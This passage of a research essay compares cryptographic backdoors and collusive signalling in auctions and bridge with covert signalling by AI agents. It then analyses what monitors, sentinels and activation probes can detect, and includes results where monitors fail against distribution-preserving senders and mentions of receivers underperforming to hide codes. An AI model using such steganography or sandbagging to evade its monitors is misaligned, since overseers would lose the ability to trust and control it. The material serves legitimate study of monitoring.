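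Suspicion grew in September 2013, when newspapers reported, based on documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST advised against using the generator that month and dropped it from its recommendations in 2014. Cryptographers widely believe that the NSA holds the secret number, which would let it read some encrypted internet traffic, and Yung, Russell and colleagues (2015) call the generator "backdoored" in slides for a talk. Nobody has published the number. The mathematics shows that a backdoor was possible, but the evidence that the NSA created and used one is documentary and circumstantial.

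Young and Yung treat the public specification as honest and define a backdoored device by its departure from that specification. In Dual EC, the suspected backdoor was in the specification itself, so a programmer who followed it exactly would have installed the backdoor, and testing for conformity could not have exposed it. Shumow and Ferguson could warn of the possible backdoor because the design was public and included two unexplained constants that anyone could examine.

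### Algorithm-substitution attacks and the 2014 theorem

The 2013 revelations of mass surveillance prompted cryptographers to ask which encryption schemes a government could subvert on a large scale without its citizens noticing. Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway (2014), in *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance*, study this question for symmetric encryption, in which sender and receiver share one secret key. In an *algorithm-substitution attack*, an attacker, whom they call "big brother", replaces the sender's encryption program with a subverted one containing an extra key that only the attacker knows.

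They require at least *decryptability*, meaning that the receiver's ordinary program must always recover the right message from the subverted program's output. Without this condition, the subverted program could send the user's key in place of the message, and there would be little hope of security. But users would soon notice such an attack, because their messages would no longer arrive.

Two imaginary games define the rest. In each of them, a coin toss decides whether a player sees encrypted messages from the real program or the subverted one, and the player has to guess which. In the detection game, the player represents the users, who know their own keys but not the attacker's. In the surveillance game, the player is the attacker, who knows the extra key but not the users' keys. Performance in either game is the player's *advantage*:

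advantage = 2 × Pr[correct guess] − 1

The advantage is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for a player who is always right. A subversion is undetectable if every practical test by the users has a negligible advantage. A scheme is secure against surveillance if the attacker's advantage is negligible for every subversion that meets the decryptability condition. The second requirement is deliberately strict. It means the attacker cannot even tell whether the subverted program is running, and so cannot learn anything from it.

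The first result applies to most encryption schemes in use. If a scheme always turned the same message into the same *ciphertext*, or encrypted text, an eavesdropper would notice repetitions. Many schemes avoid this by mixing in new random numbers (they are *randomised*), and they keep no record from one message to the next (they are *stateless*). Bellare and colleagues prove that an attacker can subvert practically any such scheme that uses at least about seven random bits per message. The subverted program can leak the whole key over as many messages as the key has bits, which is 128 for a common key length. The proof also requires a mild condition, that different random numbers lead to different ciphertexts.

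Knowing their own keys barely helps the users. If the scheme uses r random bits per message and a test examines q ciphertexts, the advantage in the detection game is at most

q / 2ᵈ, where d = 2ʳ

plus a term that is negligible as long as the attacker's own cryptography is sound. With r = 7, a million ciphertexts give the users an advantage of about 2⁻¹⁰⁸. More random bits make the bound smaller still, so the randomness that protects a message from eavesdroppers also gives a subverted program more cover.

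The second result is that stateful schemes with *unique ciphertexts* resist subversion. If sender and receiver both keep a *state*, such as a count of the messages so far, a scheme can avoid repetitions without random numbers and so be deterministic. A deterministic scheme may still be open to subversion, because the receiver's program may accept ciphertexts other than the one the honest sender would produce for a message, as with ECDSA under a fixed rule. Bellare and colleagues therefore require that, for any key, message, accompanying data and state, the receiver's program decrypts at most one ciphertext to that message. For every scheme that meets this requirement, and every subversion that meets the decryptability condition, the attacker's advantage is exactly 0.

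The subverted program must produce a ciphertext that decrypts to the right message. Only one ciphertext does, and the honest program would produce the same one. The two programs' outputs are therefore identical, so the attacker cannot tell them apart, even with an extra key and unlimited computing power. This argument does not depend on the cipher being hard to break. The usual guarantees of encryption would not apply here, because they assume an opponent without the user's key, and the subverted program has it. Bellare and colleagues also describe how to convert widely used schemes into ones with unique ciphertexts without losing efficiency.

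The theorem covers only the content of ciphertexts. A subverted program could still leak the key through the timing of its messages, or another part of the same internet protocol could leak it through a random number it uses. Yung and colleagues point out that the proof assumes honest key generation, which Young and Yung had already shown an attacker might subvert. The theorem also requires every ciphertext to be decryptable, so it does not cover a program that very rarely sends an undecryptable message, which users would probably blame on a bad connection. Bellare and colleagues acknowledge the limited scope of their work, but argue that blocking one route forces an attacker onto others that may be less attractive. They offer no evidence on whether any agency has carried out such attacks.

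They sum up their findings as "the danger of choice". Protocol designers often leave options open to suit different vendors or settle a political disagreement. If outsiders cannot verify how a program uses those options, each option can become a channel.

### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

The logic of the uniqueness theorem applies directly to AI agents, although none of this work is about them. The receiver's decryption program corresponds to the checker, and the set of acceptable ciphertexts corresponds to the choice set. If the checker accepts exactly one action and blocks all others, the content of the action is the same regardless of who built the agent or what it intends. Nobody has to understand the agent or specify how it should make decisions. The hard part is writing such a checker, as it is with proofs.

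Detection is harder to transfer to agents, because both games compare the suspect program with a real one that has an exact specification. If the real program should draw a 128-bit number uniformly at random, for instance, each bit should be 1 half the time. An agent usually has no such specification. When eight suppliers quote the same price for crates, nobody has specified how often an honest agent should pick one with a short notice period. A lopsided record of choices might reflect a signal, a harmless habit or a sensible preference that the policy does not mention. A sender inside an agent therefore needs less disguise than one inside a cipher, where the output has to match a known distribution almost perfectly.

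A defender could use an earlier version of the agent, or another developer's model, as the honest standard. Comparing the agent with it would show whether the agent had changed or was unusual, but the standard might leak too, just as a faithful copy of Dual EC contained the suspected backdoor. A better test is to change the secret and compare the same agent's choices, which requires no outside standard. This should reveal whether the choices depend on the secret in a plain way, but it might fail against a deliberate backdoor that used encryption. In the detection game, users can choose the messages and compare as many keys as they like, and they still learn almost nothing.

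How an agent came by its behaviour therefore matters. Someone plants a kleptographic backdoor on purpose and keeps the only key. An agent may instead have picked up a habit in training, as the agents in Shahriar and colleagues' tests may have done when they chose the option that matched a user's private fact. In that case nobody designed the signal or holds a key to it, and nothing protects it from discovery. Young and Yung's results describe the worst that a capable attacker could build into a device. They are not evidence that ordinary training produces anything so well hidden, but they remain relevant to an agent that someone has tampered with.

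A learnt habit is easier to find than a planted backdoor but may be harder to avoid. Young and Yung's advice to buy from a trustworthy source makes sense when the danger is a dishonest manufacturer, but it helps less if an honest developer can ship an agent with a revealing habit that nobody intended. Reading the code is also less useful for an agent than for a cipher. When a cipher's outputs reveal nothing, Bellare and colleagues leave users with reverse engineering, which lets an expert compare each step with the specification. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of learnt numbers, and there is no specification to compare them with.

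## People who signalled within the rules: spectrum auctions and bridge

People can signal through permitted choices without using a cipher. In a US auction of radio licences in 1996 and 1997, several companies apparently sent each other messages in the last digits of valid bids. In 2015, other players accused Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes, then the two top-ranked bridge players in the world, of describing their hands to each other by the angle at which they laid down their cards. The rules allowed each bid and each card individually. The auctioneer responded by changing the form of the bids. The bridge case ended when a court ruled that the accusers had not proved their charge.

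### Messages in the last three digits

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the US airwaves, has auctioned spectrum licences since 1994. It sells many licences at once, in rounds, and the auction ends only when a round passes with no new bid on any licence. In *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, Cramton and Schwartz (1999) studied a sale with 153 registered bidders and three licences in each of 493 numbered markets. After every round, the FCC published all the bids and the bidders' names.

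A bid could be any whole number of dollars above a minimum. Many bids ran to hundreds of thousands or millions, so bidders could use the last three digits to identify a market at almost no cost. USWest and McLeod, for example, kept outbidding each other for Rochester, Minnesota, market 378. McLeod also held the high bid for Waterloo, Iowa, at $287,000, which nobody had challenged for 35 rounds. USWest then bid $313,378 for Waterloo, and McLeod had to bid $345,000 to get it back. When McLeod bid for Rochester again, USWest bid $62,378 for another of McLeod's markets, and McLeod gave up Rochester.

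Without the digits, a bid for Waterloo could have meant many things. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Omnipoint Corp.; United States v. 21st Century Bidding Corp* (1998) lists several ordinary reasons for a sudden bid: a company may have wanted the licence all along, changed its plans, spotted a bargain, or needed to stay active to keep its right to bid later. Including a market number in the bid removed this ambiguity. The department interpreted such bids as offers to stay out of a rival's market if the rival did the same, and as threats to bid there otherwise.

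The signals therefore let companies divide licences without a meeting or a phone call. By the department's account, Omnipoint ended its bids for two licences that mattered to NextWave with 444, Toledo's number. NextWave stopped bidding for Toledo, although it would have paid more, and Omnipoint then stopped bidding for the other two. *Collusive Bidding* (2000), a second article by Cramton and Schwartz, says the auction's openness made this possible, since bidders who can see everything can propose a division and punish anyone who departs from it.

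### Who signalled and what they paid

Cramton and Schwartz searched the auction's 23,157 bids with a program and then checked the candidates by eye. They confirmed 37 bouts of retaliation, 23 with market numbers in the bids' digits and 14 without. The retaliating company won the licence it wanted in 12 of the 23 and 7 of the 14, about half the time in each group. The samples are small and the sorting was partly subjective, but there is no sign that the digits made retaliation more effective, though they certainly made it easier for outsiders to spot.

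Even so, a bid could end in a market's number without referring to that market. Nearly half of all three-digit endings happen to match one of the 493 markets. Cramton and Schwartz ignored 1,551 bids that ended in 1, because the bidders were more likely trying to beat a rival by a dollar than signalling an interest in market 1, Aberdeen, South Dakota. One company ended many bids with 011 as a kind of signature.

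Six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly. They won 476 of the 1,479 licences, which made up about 40% of the spectrum measured by population. For the two blocks of licences open to companies of any size, they paid about $2.50 per inhabitant, while the other bidders paid $4.34. For the third block, which the FCC had reserved for smaller companies and where competition was stiffer, both groups paid about the same.

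Part of the gap came from Sprint, which did not signal and paid $6.16. After allowing for Sprint and for differences between markets, Cramton and Schwartz still estimated $3.06 for signallers and $4.41 for the rest. But they estimated losses of only $12 million to $18 million on licences won directly after a successful signal, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. They suspect that the threat of retaliation kept prices down even in markets where nobody retaliated. That is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from other advantages of the six signallers, which included AT&T. Cramton and Schwartz stress that their evidence is circumstantial and make no claim about what any bidder intended.

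### Lawsuits and preset bids

People disagreed about whether the bidders had broken a rule. A rival, High Plains, complained to the FCC about Mercury, another of the six. According to the trade paper RCR Wireless, Mercury answered that trailing numbers and retaliation were common in these auctions and that no FCC rule prohibited them. The Department of Justice held that the rules had not authorised coded bids. Both statements can be true, because rules often neither forbid nor authorise an action.

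In November 1998 the Department of Justice sued Mercury, Omnipoint and 21st Century Bidding under antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between competitors not to compete, however they reach them. In *Justice Department Sues Three Firms Over FCC Auction Practices* (1998), the department's antitrust chief, Joel Klein, called the invitations "as clear and unmistakable as those traditionally made in person or by phone". The companies agreed to settle without admitting anything, and almost two years after the auction no court had decided what any bidder had meant. The proposed settlements would bar them for ten years from putting information that identifies a licence into the price of a bid. The department chose not to pursue damages, which would probably have required a full trial.

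*Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) describes the FCC's remedy, *click-box bidding*, in which each bidder picks from a short menu of preset amounts instead of typing one. Three free digits can carry up to about 10 bits, whereas a choice from a menu of nine amounts can carry at most 3.2. In practice, the menu amounts can have carried very little information, because bidders almost always chose the minimum. In two auctions with nine-item menus, 1.5% or less of bids exceeded the minimum, compared with 49% in an earlier auction, in 1995–96, with typed bids.

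Restricting bidders to a menu of prices does not stop them from signalling through where and when they bid. In a 2006 auction, T-Mobile had held the high bid for Hawaii for about sixty rounds when Cavalier Wireless outbid it. In the next round, T-Mobile retook Hawaii and, for the only time in the auction, bid on Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier had long been in the lead. Cavalier took Columbia back and never bid on Hawaii again.

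For its 2008 auction, the FCC therefore also hid the bidders' names until the end. On their strictest test, Bajari and Yeo found 38 episodes of apparent retaliation in the 2006 auction and 17 in 2008, although the later auction had more than twice as many bids. They caution that the licences and the industry had also changed. Some of the 17 were probably coincidences, since a bidder that cannot see who has outbid it will find it hard to punish the right company. Still, the two changes to the bidding format restricted signalling in a way the lawsuits could not, because they applied to every bidder and did not require anyone to establish a bidder's purpose.

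### The angle of a card

Bridge is a card game between two pairs of partners, and no player can see another's hand at the start. After an auction, one defender starts the play by laying a card face up on the table, called the *opening lead*. Partners may inform each other through their choice of card, using conventions they disclose to their opponents, but not through the way they play it. The laws of bridge call a prearranged secret code "the gravest possible offence". A card counts as played whatever its angle on the table, so a single lead cannot show that anyone has broken this law.

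The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Fulvio Fantoni & Claudio Nunes v. European Bridge League* (2018) sets out the allegation and the evidence. Maaijke Mevius, a Dutch amateur, watched videos of the 2014 European championships, in which the pair played for Monaco. She noticed that they laid some leads vertically and others horizontally, and proposed that a vertical card meant the leader held an ace, king or queen in that suit that the other players had not yet seen. Kit Woolsey, a professional player, tested a slightly fuller version of her theory on ten matches and found that it predicted 82 of 85 leads. The pair denied the accusation.

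Nicolas Hammond, an expert for the European Bridge League, then counted 112 leads from all 13 matches:

| Position of the card | Unseen high honour | No unseen high honour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vertical | 42 | 5 |
| Horizontal | 3 | 62 |

Hammond calculated that if the pair had placed their cards at random, the chance of a match this close would have been about 1 in 7 × 10²⁰. The angle of each lead leaked roughly 0.6 bits, out of a possible 0.97, about whether there was an unseen honour. Four of the eight exceptions were leads of a player's only card in the suit, which Woolsey's version treated separately. Hammond counted these four as misses, which favoured the players.

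In July 2016 the league banned both men from its events for five years and banned them from playing as a partnership for life. When they appealed, one of their experts, Miguel Angel Canela, objected that a hypothesis drawn from data will always fit that data, and illustrated this with a contrived rival code. The league responded with evidence from matches that Mevius had not used. It set aside four leads from seven of these matches and found that all 27 vertical cards came with an unseen high honour, while none of the 32 horizontal ones did. In another 20 leads from the 2013 world championship, it found one exception.

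### Why the court was not satisfied

In January 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport set aside the league's decision by a majority. The court's standard of proof, "comfortable satisfaction", lies between a balance of probability and proof beyond reasonable doubt, and is higher for more serious charges. The majority doubted that the alleged code could have worked. At least 15 cards lay roughly diagonally and would have confused a partner, as would the eight exceptions. A bridge expert for the players studied more than 50 hands. He judged that the code could not apply in 21 of them, and that in five the pair's play made no sense if they had the information. The league's expert reviewed no more than ten hands and could only guess at the reasons. Two of the league's statisticians also conceded that they might be looking at only part of a code.

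Some of these objections are weaker than others. A partner can still learn from a code with occasional errors, and the figure of 0.6 bits already includes the misses. The majority complained that the league had left out diagonal cards. That was true of a later calculation, but in the first count Hammond had assigned every diagonal card to the nearer position. The majority's specific criticisms of the fresh data concern the poor video from 2013 and don't address the seven matches without an exception.

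The majority was more convincing about what the league had to prove. A tiny probability rules out random placement, but it doesn't show that two people agreed on a particular code and used it, which was the charge. Marjolaine Viret, another expert for the players, warned against confusing the probability of the evidence if someone is innocent with the probability that they are innocent given the evidence. According to the league, the players never offered another explanation for the pattern. The majority added that its ruling did not mean the players were innocent of any wrongdoing, and that better data might lead to a different result.

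The league decided against a further appeal. According to the bridge news site Neapolitan Club, the league's lawyer thought an appeal had minimal chances and that even a successful one would only send the case back to the same panel. Neapolitan Club later reported that the Italian federation's three-year suspension had also been overturned. The league nevertheless continued to keep the pair out of its events, according to *EBL blijft Fantoni en Nunes weren* (2018), an article in the Dutch bridge magazine IMP.

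### Screens, bidding cards and trays

Major tournaments had long tried to remove such choices physically. A screen runs diagonally across the table so that partners cannot see each other during the bidding, and it continues below the table to keep their feet apart. Players bid with printed cards, which eliminates tone of voice, and pass them under the screen on a tray. But a flap in the screen has to open for the play of the hand so that everyone can see the cards, and this leaves the angle of a lead visible.

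Printed bidding cards also leave players some freedom in how they place them. The Court of Arbitration for Sport noted that the American league had punished the same pair over a different alleged code, which combined noises with the spacing of the cards. If the allegation was right, the pair was signalling partly through the cards that had replaced spoken bids. On tablets, every lead would appear at the same angle, but players could still vary how long they took.

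### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

The companies bidding in the auctions signalled on their own behalf and at the public treasury's expense, whereas a purchasing agent that reveals a pending sale harms the principal it works for. The principal can often keep the secret from the agent, but an auctioneer such as the FCC cannot stop a company from knowing which licences it wants.

Companies that had arranged nothing beforehand also had to make their messages obvious to a rival, so economists and prosecutors could understand them too. Agents that share a key, or that run on copies of the same model, might not need to signal so openly. Fines and bans deter people with money and careers to lose, but they can affect an agent only through whoever builds or deploys it.

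Evidence is easier to get from an agent than from a person. An operator can give an agent the same situation again with one detail changed and see whether its choice changes, although an agent that recognises the test may behave differently. Nobody could deal Fantoni the same hand again with only the king removed to see whether he turned the card. An operator also does not need to satisfy a court before replacing an agent it suspects.

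Preset bids worked because honest bidders did not need to choose the final digits of their bids. It is much harder to draw up a similar list of allowed outputs for an agent that writes letters or software, because most differences in wording or structure also affect how well the letter or program does its job.

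## What a monitor can and cannot establish

A passive monitor looks for signalling by comparing an agent's outputs with those an honest agent would have produced, so it can succeed only if the two differ. In steganography, the usual measure of this difference is *relative entropy*, which Christian Cachin proposed for the purpose in 1998. Write P(x) for the probability that an honest agent produces output x, and Q(x) for the probability that the suspected agent does. Then

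D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. When it is positive, its size determines how fast evidence builds up.

### How evidence builds up

For each output, the monitor can calculate the *likelihood ratio* Q(x)/P(x). A ratio of 2 means that a signalling agent is twice as likely as an honest one to produce that output. If the outputs are independent, the monitor can multiply their ratios. No test with the same rate of false alarms catches more signallers than one based on this ratio, a classical result that *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) uses as its starting point. Each output from an honest agent lowers the base-2 logarithm of the running product by D(P ‖ Q) on average, so the evidence grows in proportion to the number of outputs. But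 if P and Q are identical, every ratio is 1, and the product stays at 1 however long the monitor watches.

Suppose a purchasing service runs the crate-buying agent for many unrelated clients, half of which are about to be sold. An honest agent picks a supplier with a short notice period half the time. A signalling agent does so three times in four for a client about to be sold and one time in four for any other, which is also half the time across all clients. Each order leaks about 0.19 bits to the supplier, yet even a million orders give the monitor no evidence unless it knows which clients are about to be sold. The agent needs no skill to achieve this, because the two rates average to one half when half the clients are about to be sold.

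If 60% of the clients were about to be sold, the signalling agent would pick short notice 55% of the time. The monitor would then gain about 0.007 bits of evidence per order and would need an average of roughly 1,400 orders to favour signalling by 1,000 to 1. Each supplier would still gain about 0.18 bits from a single order, roughly 25 times as much as the monitor.

A monitor has a better chance of detecting the signalling when the secret stays the same. If all the orders come from one company, the signalling agent's choices tend to cluster, because the same pending sale influences each one. Two successive orders are of the same type 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for the honest agent. Pandey and colleagues therefore stress that a monitor has to compare whole records, not just the frequency of each output. They add that, under suitable conditions, even an unchanging secret can leak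 without changing the probabilities of the whole record.

An honest agent that is monitored continuously will eventually produce a suspicious streak. Rose and colleagues therefore propose that the monitor raise an alarm only when the running product exceeds 1/α, which keeps the probability of ever accusing an honest agent to at most α. For a 1% risk, the threshold is 100. This test usually takes longer to confirm signalling than one with a length fixed in advance, and it requires the monitor to specify Q, or what signalling would look like. When several agents might be colluding and nobody knows which, Rose and colleagues know of no test that works best in every case.

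### The same totals, different leakage

Pandey and colleagues ask what a monitor could establish if it did not have to estimate anything. They give it the distribution of the private states, the behaviour of the honest sender and the receiver, the kinds of attack to suspect, and the exact probability of every message. They withhold only a *trusted pairing*, a reliable record of the private state behind each message. Network logs contain no such record, and giving it to the monitor would disclose the private data.

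The bridge case shows how much depends on this record. Nicolas Hammond could count how often a vertical card came with an unseen high honour because he had both the videos and the players' hands. If he had known only that 47 leads were vertical and 65 horizontal, and that 45 came with an unseen high honour and 67 without, any of the three rows below would have fit what he knew.

| | Vertical, honour | Vertical, no honour | Horizontal, honour | Horizontal, no honour | Leakage per lead |
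| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No connection | 19 | 28 | 26 | 39 | About 0 bits |
| Hammond's count | 42 | 5 | 3 | 62 | 0.61 bits |
| Closest possible connection | 45 | 2 | 0 | 65 | 0.87 bits |

Pandey and colleagues prove that this always happens, apart from two trivial exceptions. For a given distribution of private states and a given distribution of messages, the leakage can take any value from zero to some maximum, depending on the sender. The maximum is zero only if the private state has just one possible value or the sender has just one possible message. For example, if every bridge player had to lay cards at the same angle, the angle could reveal nothing.

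Observing the receiver as well does not reduce the uncertainty about leakage. The receiver in this model sees only the message and reacts to each message with fixed probabilities, so two senders with the same distribution of messages produce the same distribution of reactions. Changing the measure of leakage doesn't remove the uncertainty either. Pandey and colleagues find similar intervals for other common measures, including how much a message improves an observer's single best guess at the secret.

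An auditor can also underestimate the total leak by multiplying the maximum for one message by the number of messages. Suppose the secret is a fair coin toss, and the sender uses one of two messages two thirds of the time and the other the rest of the time. A single message can then leak at most 0.459 bits. Two messages about two separate coin tosses can leak 1.099 bits in total, even if the sender learns the second result only after sending the first message. If the sender knows both results from the beginning, they can leak 1.394 bits. The cruder limit of one bit per choice between two messages still holds.

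### Why one sender reveals 4 bits and the other 5

A stricter audit would check the messages separately for each task. The two senders that direct each incident to one of 16 destinations pass even this audit, although one fills the extra field in each message with the result of a coin toss and the other with a private bit.

The difference in leakage follows from a version of the formula for mutual information:

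I(S; Z) = H(S) + H(Z) − H(S, Z)

The private state S consists of a destination and a private bit, so it has 16 × 2 = 32 equally likely values and an entropy of 5 bits. The message Z also has 32 equally likely forms and an entropy of 5 bits. The last term, H(S, Z), measures the uncertainty about the state and message together.

With the coin-tossing sender, each state can lead to two messages, so there are 64 equally likely combinations of state and message, or 6 bits. The leakage is 5 + 5 − 6 = 4 bits. With the copying sender, each state leads to one message, so there are 32 combinations, or 5 bits, and the leakage is 5 + 5 − 5 = 5 bits.

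The auditor also could not distinguish these two senders from one that sometimes copied the private bit and otherwise tossed a coin. The audit is therefore compatible with any total leakage from 4 to 5 bits. The task itself accounts for 4 bits, so the unnecessary leakage could be anywhere from zero to the maximum of 1 bit.

An auditor with a trusted record of the private bit behind each message can start to distinguish the two senders from the first message. The copying sender's extra field always matches the private bit, while the coin-tossing sender's matches only half the time. If the two senders are equally likely beforehand, an auditor who accuses the sender of copying whenever the bits match will be right three times in four after one message. After ten messages, the coin-tossing sender has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of having matched every time.

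An auditor who had every private state paired exactly with its message could calculate the leakage directly. That figure would not account for a secret key shared by the sender and receiver, which may let the receiver learn more from the messages than someone without the key.

### When an audit does settle the leakage

In the notation for dividing a private state, R stands for the facts the task needs and N for the rest. Pandey and colleagues prove that an audit of the messages for each value of R settles the total leakage if and only if, for every such value, at least one of two things holds:

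- R already determines N, so the agent has no further secrets to reveal.
- R already determines the honest message, so an agent that passes the audit has no choice to make.

A travel agent program that knows only a client's destination and dates would satisfy the first condition if the booking needs both. An order system that allows exactly one supplier for each set of requirements would satisfy the second. The second condition is close to Bellare and colleagues' requirement of unique ciphertexts. An error-free canonical interface, which reduces each message to its task content, satisfies the second condition by design. Outside these cases, even the exact distribution of messages is not enough to determine the leakage, so neither a better monitor nor more data of the same kind would help.

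The theorem covers every sender that could produce the audited messages, however unlikely, including ones that nobody would build and that training would never produce. An auditor who had good reason to think that an agent could behave in only a few ways might be able to rule out the harmful ones, but that reason would have to come from something other than the messages.

### Monitors against a small language model

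Pandey and colleagues also tested monitors on messages from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They wrote 64 synthetic incident records, four for each of 16 routes, and told the model to report the fault and its severity without revealing the administrative details. The secret was one yes-or-no fact about those details.

An experiment compared the honest model with two signalling senders over 8,192 test rounds. One sender changed how often particular messages appeared, and a receiver recovered the secret in every round. The other aimed to keep the distribution of messages intact, and the receiver recovered the secret in 97.72% of rounds. Neither sender's signalling had a noticeable effect on the work. The senders routed 98.60% and 98.95% of incidents correctly, compared with 98.90% for the honest model.

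Each monitor's result is an *AUC* ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that the monitor gives a higher suspicion score to a random message from the signalling sender than to a random message from the honest model, with ties counting as half. A monitor that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that always scores the signalling sender's message higher has an AUC of 1.

| What the monitor used | Messages per score | AUC, sender that changed the distribution | AUC, sender that kept it |
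| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layout and length | 1 | 0.504 | 0.503 |
| Short sequences of characters | 1 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| How improbable the honest model would find the message | 1 | 0.496 | 0.495 |
| The first sender's selection rule | 1 | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| The first sender's selection rule | 16 | 0.972 | 0.540 |
| The true secret and the way to read it | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The generic monitors in the top three rows did no better than chance. A monitor that knew the selection rule did slightly better on single messages and much better on groups of 16, as expected when a small difference accumulates. But against the sender that kept the distribution intact, it barely improved with more messages, and its 95% interval for groups of 16 (0.450 to 0.633) included chance. Only a monitor that knew the true secret caught both senders reliably.

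The share of signallers a monitor catches depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept, so an AUC of 0.972 does not mean that it catches 97% of them. At the threshold Pandey and colleagues had set beforehand, the monitor flagged 36 of the 64 groups from the first sender and one of the 64 honest groups. A threshold can also produce more false alarms than intended. The monitor that looked for improbable messages was supposed to flag about 5% of honest ones, but in the test it flagged 14.06% of them and 14.26% of the signalling sender's.

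These figures come from one small model and one artificial task. Pandey and colleagues added the second sender after the main experiment, and the groups consisted of 16 separate rounds, not conversations. A stronger model might produce messages that are easier or harder to monitor. The monitors that used the honest model's probabilities had an advantage over real ones because they could score each message against all 64 possible records. The monitors' poor result against the second sender is less likely to depend on the model, because the theory predicts it.

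### Why discreet agents are harder to monitor

The honest model was instructed not to include administrative details, but 18.8% of its messages contained at least one. Pandey and colleagues estimate that its messages carried about 0.26 bits of information about the secret. This leakage provided most of the evidence available to the monitor.

Suppose the signalling sender favours a message when the secret is "yes" and avoids it when the secret is "no". If the two cases are equally common and the honest model uses the message equally often in both, the increase in one case offsets the decrease in the other, and the message's overall frequency stays the same. If the honest model already uses the message mostly when the secret is "yes", the increase outweighs the decrease, and the message becomes noticeably more common overall.

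Pandey and colleagues prove that, for their first sender and a balanced secret, the change in the distribution of messages is proportional to how strongly honest messages depend on the secret. They calculated from the honest messages alone that no monitor could exceed an AUC of 0.671 on single messages from this sender. The monitor that knew the selection rule reached 0.645, so a better monitor could improve on it by at most 0.026.

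If every honest message depends half as much on the secret, a monitor needs roughly four times as many messages. If honest messages don't depend on the secret at all, no number is enough. Training an agent to be more discreet therefore reduces accidental leakage but also makes this kind of deliberate signalling harder to detect. An indiscreet agent would leak to everyone, so this is no reason to keep one, but an operator shouldn't expect the same training to solve both problems.

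A monitor may fail even when the distributions differ, because finding the difference could take too much computation. As Schroeder de Witt notes, cryptographic work shows that, under suitably strong assumptions, no efficient passive monitor can detect certain hidden exchanges.

### Measuring what the receiver gains

So far the monitor has had an honest distribution for comparison, but none may exist for a language model's written reasoning. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, point out that building one is circular, since an auditor would first need to know which samples were free of hidden content. Normal reasoning also varies from model to model. They propose looking instead at what a message enables its receiver to do.

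Their method compares the receiver with a *sentinel*, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know any private code. Both attempt a task with a known right answer, once with the message and once without it. The *steganographic gap* is the difference between their gains:

gap = (receiver's score with the message − without it) − (sentinel's score with the message − without it)

The normalised gap is the receiver's gain minus the sentinel's, divided by the receiver's gain. It is 0 if the sentinel benefits as much as the receiver and 1 if only the receiver benefits.

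In one test, Anwar and colleagues trained models to track a series of coin flips using private codewords. The reasoning raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points. A sentinel that knew some of the codewords gained 37 points, for a normalised gap of 0.29. For a sentinel that knew none, the gap was 0.92. Giving a sentinel more time to think narrowed the gap, because it began to work out the codewords. They also trained a model to paraphrase the reasoning, which almost eliminated the gap, mainly by making the content accessible to the sentinel.

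This method can reveal signalling that leaves the distribution of messages unchanged. That does not contradict Pandey and colleagues' finding that observing the receiver adds nothing, because Anwar and colleagues' auditor sets the task and knows the right answer. If the task is to state the secret, the auditor in effect has a trusted pairing.

The method works only if an auditor can intercept the message, show it to both models, observe their responses without real-world consequences, and see the effect of any hidden content during the test. A company can arrange this when it runs the receiving model itself, but it can't ask a crate supplier to make the same decision twice, with and without the order. Schroeder de Witt adds that in real use, monitoring a signal's effects helps only if they appear early enough for someone to prevent the harm.

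The measured gap also depends on the choice of task. Anwar and colleagues partly disguised written reasoning by changing the words but leaving the numbers legible. The gap was close to zero when the sentinel had to solve the original problem, but large when it had to find remarks that the model was being evaluated. An auditor who had tested only the first task would have missed the large gap. Anwar and colleagues suggest using a set of tasks based on specific threats, which is sensible but still covers only the threats that somebody thought of.

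A sentinel that is weaker than the receiver may gain less from an innocent message, and the gap will look like evidence of a code. Repeating the test with several capable sentinels helps to distinguish a code from a difference in ability. A receiver that recognises the test could also perform badly on purpose to conceal its advantage. Anwar and colleagues argue that such concealment is harder here than in an ordinary test, because a receiver that ignored the message completely would look suspicious. It would have to match the sentinel's performance without knowing which sentinel the auditor was using.

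A serious leak can also produce no gap. In another test, a model summarised loan applications and then accepted or rejected them using only its summaries. In the training data, applicants with English nationality were always rejected and those with Welsh nationality always accepted. The model learnt to convey the decision through the tone of its summaries and reached about 90% accuracy, although the legitimate rule, based on income and expenses, would have given only 70%. The gap was not positive, because the sentinel could read the tone just as well. The gap therefore measures how exclusive the information is rather than how much of it leaks, so an agent that signs its user up through a trade union might produce no gap.

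### Looking inside the agent

An operator with access to a model's internals can monitor those as well as its messages. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while producing text. Rose and colleagues trained probes on committee discussions in which some agents were secretly colluding, then tested them on a simulated blackjack game. The colluding players used public signals to share information from card counting. Language models that read the transcript could not tell these games from honest ones unless they had examples of the signals. For each of four open models, the best probe method reached an AUC between 0.99 and 1.00.

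That is much better than any of Pandey and colleagues' monitors did without the secret, but the tasks differ, and the probes may have detected the instruction to collude rather than collusion itself. In Rose and colleagues' main tests, all the colluding agents had such instructions and none of the honest agents did. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) added agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A probe built by Rose and colleagues' published method could not distinguish the refusers from the colluders (AUC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman then trained a new probe with refusers as examples of innocent agents. It separated the groups perfectly, but its AUC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the agents' context.

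More encouraging results suggest that activations contain information about what an agent has decided or aims to do, beyond what its instructions say. When Mohsin and Rahman gave every agent the same prompt and let each one choose whether to collude, a probe trained on those choices had an AUC of 0.73 without the instruction in view. Probes also detected agents whose collusive goal came from training instead of a prompt, reaching an AUC of 0.995.

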